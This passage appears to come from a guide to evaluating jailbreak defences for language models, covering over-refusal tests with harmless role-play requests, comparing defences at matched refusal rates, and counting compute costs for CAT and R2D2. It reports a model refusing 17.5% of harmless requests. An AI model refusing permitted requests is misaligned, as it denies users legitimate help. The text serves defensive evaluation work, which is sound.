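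A model trained to resist jailbreaks may also learn to refuse harmless requests that look like them. The WildJailbreak collection includes harmless requests written as role-play or hypothetical scenarios, which can be used to test for this. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of such requests. The last part of the check is a short test of general ability, run in the normal chat format.

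The fairest way to compare two defences is to adjust them until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, and then compare their attack success rates. Defenders who use LoRA can make this adjustment by rescaling the adapter.

### Counting what the defence cost

A full account of the resources a defence uses includes failed runs, trial runs to choose settings, testing, data preparation and staff time, as well as the final training run. For distributional adversarial training, preparing the data probably takes more compute than the training itself. The team may only be able to estimate staff time.

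Tuning and testing can shrink the advertised relative saving in compute. One run takes 13.3 GPU-hours with CAT and 128 with R2D2, which is 9.6 times as many. If a team needs eight runs to tune either method and 70 GPU-hours to test the result, the total is about 176 GPU-hours for CAT and 1,094 for R2D2, and the ratio falls to 6.2. If CAT needs twice as many tuning runs as R2D2, the ratio falls to about 3.9, though CAT still uses much less compute.
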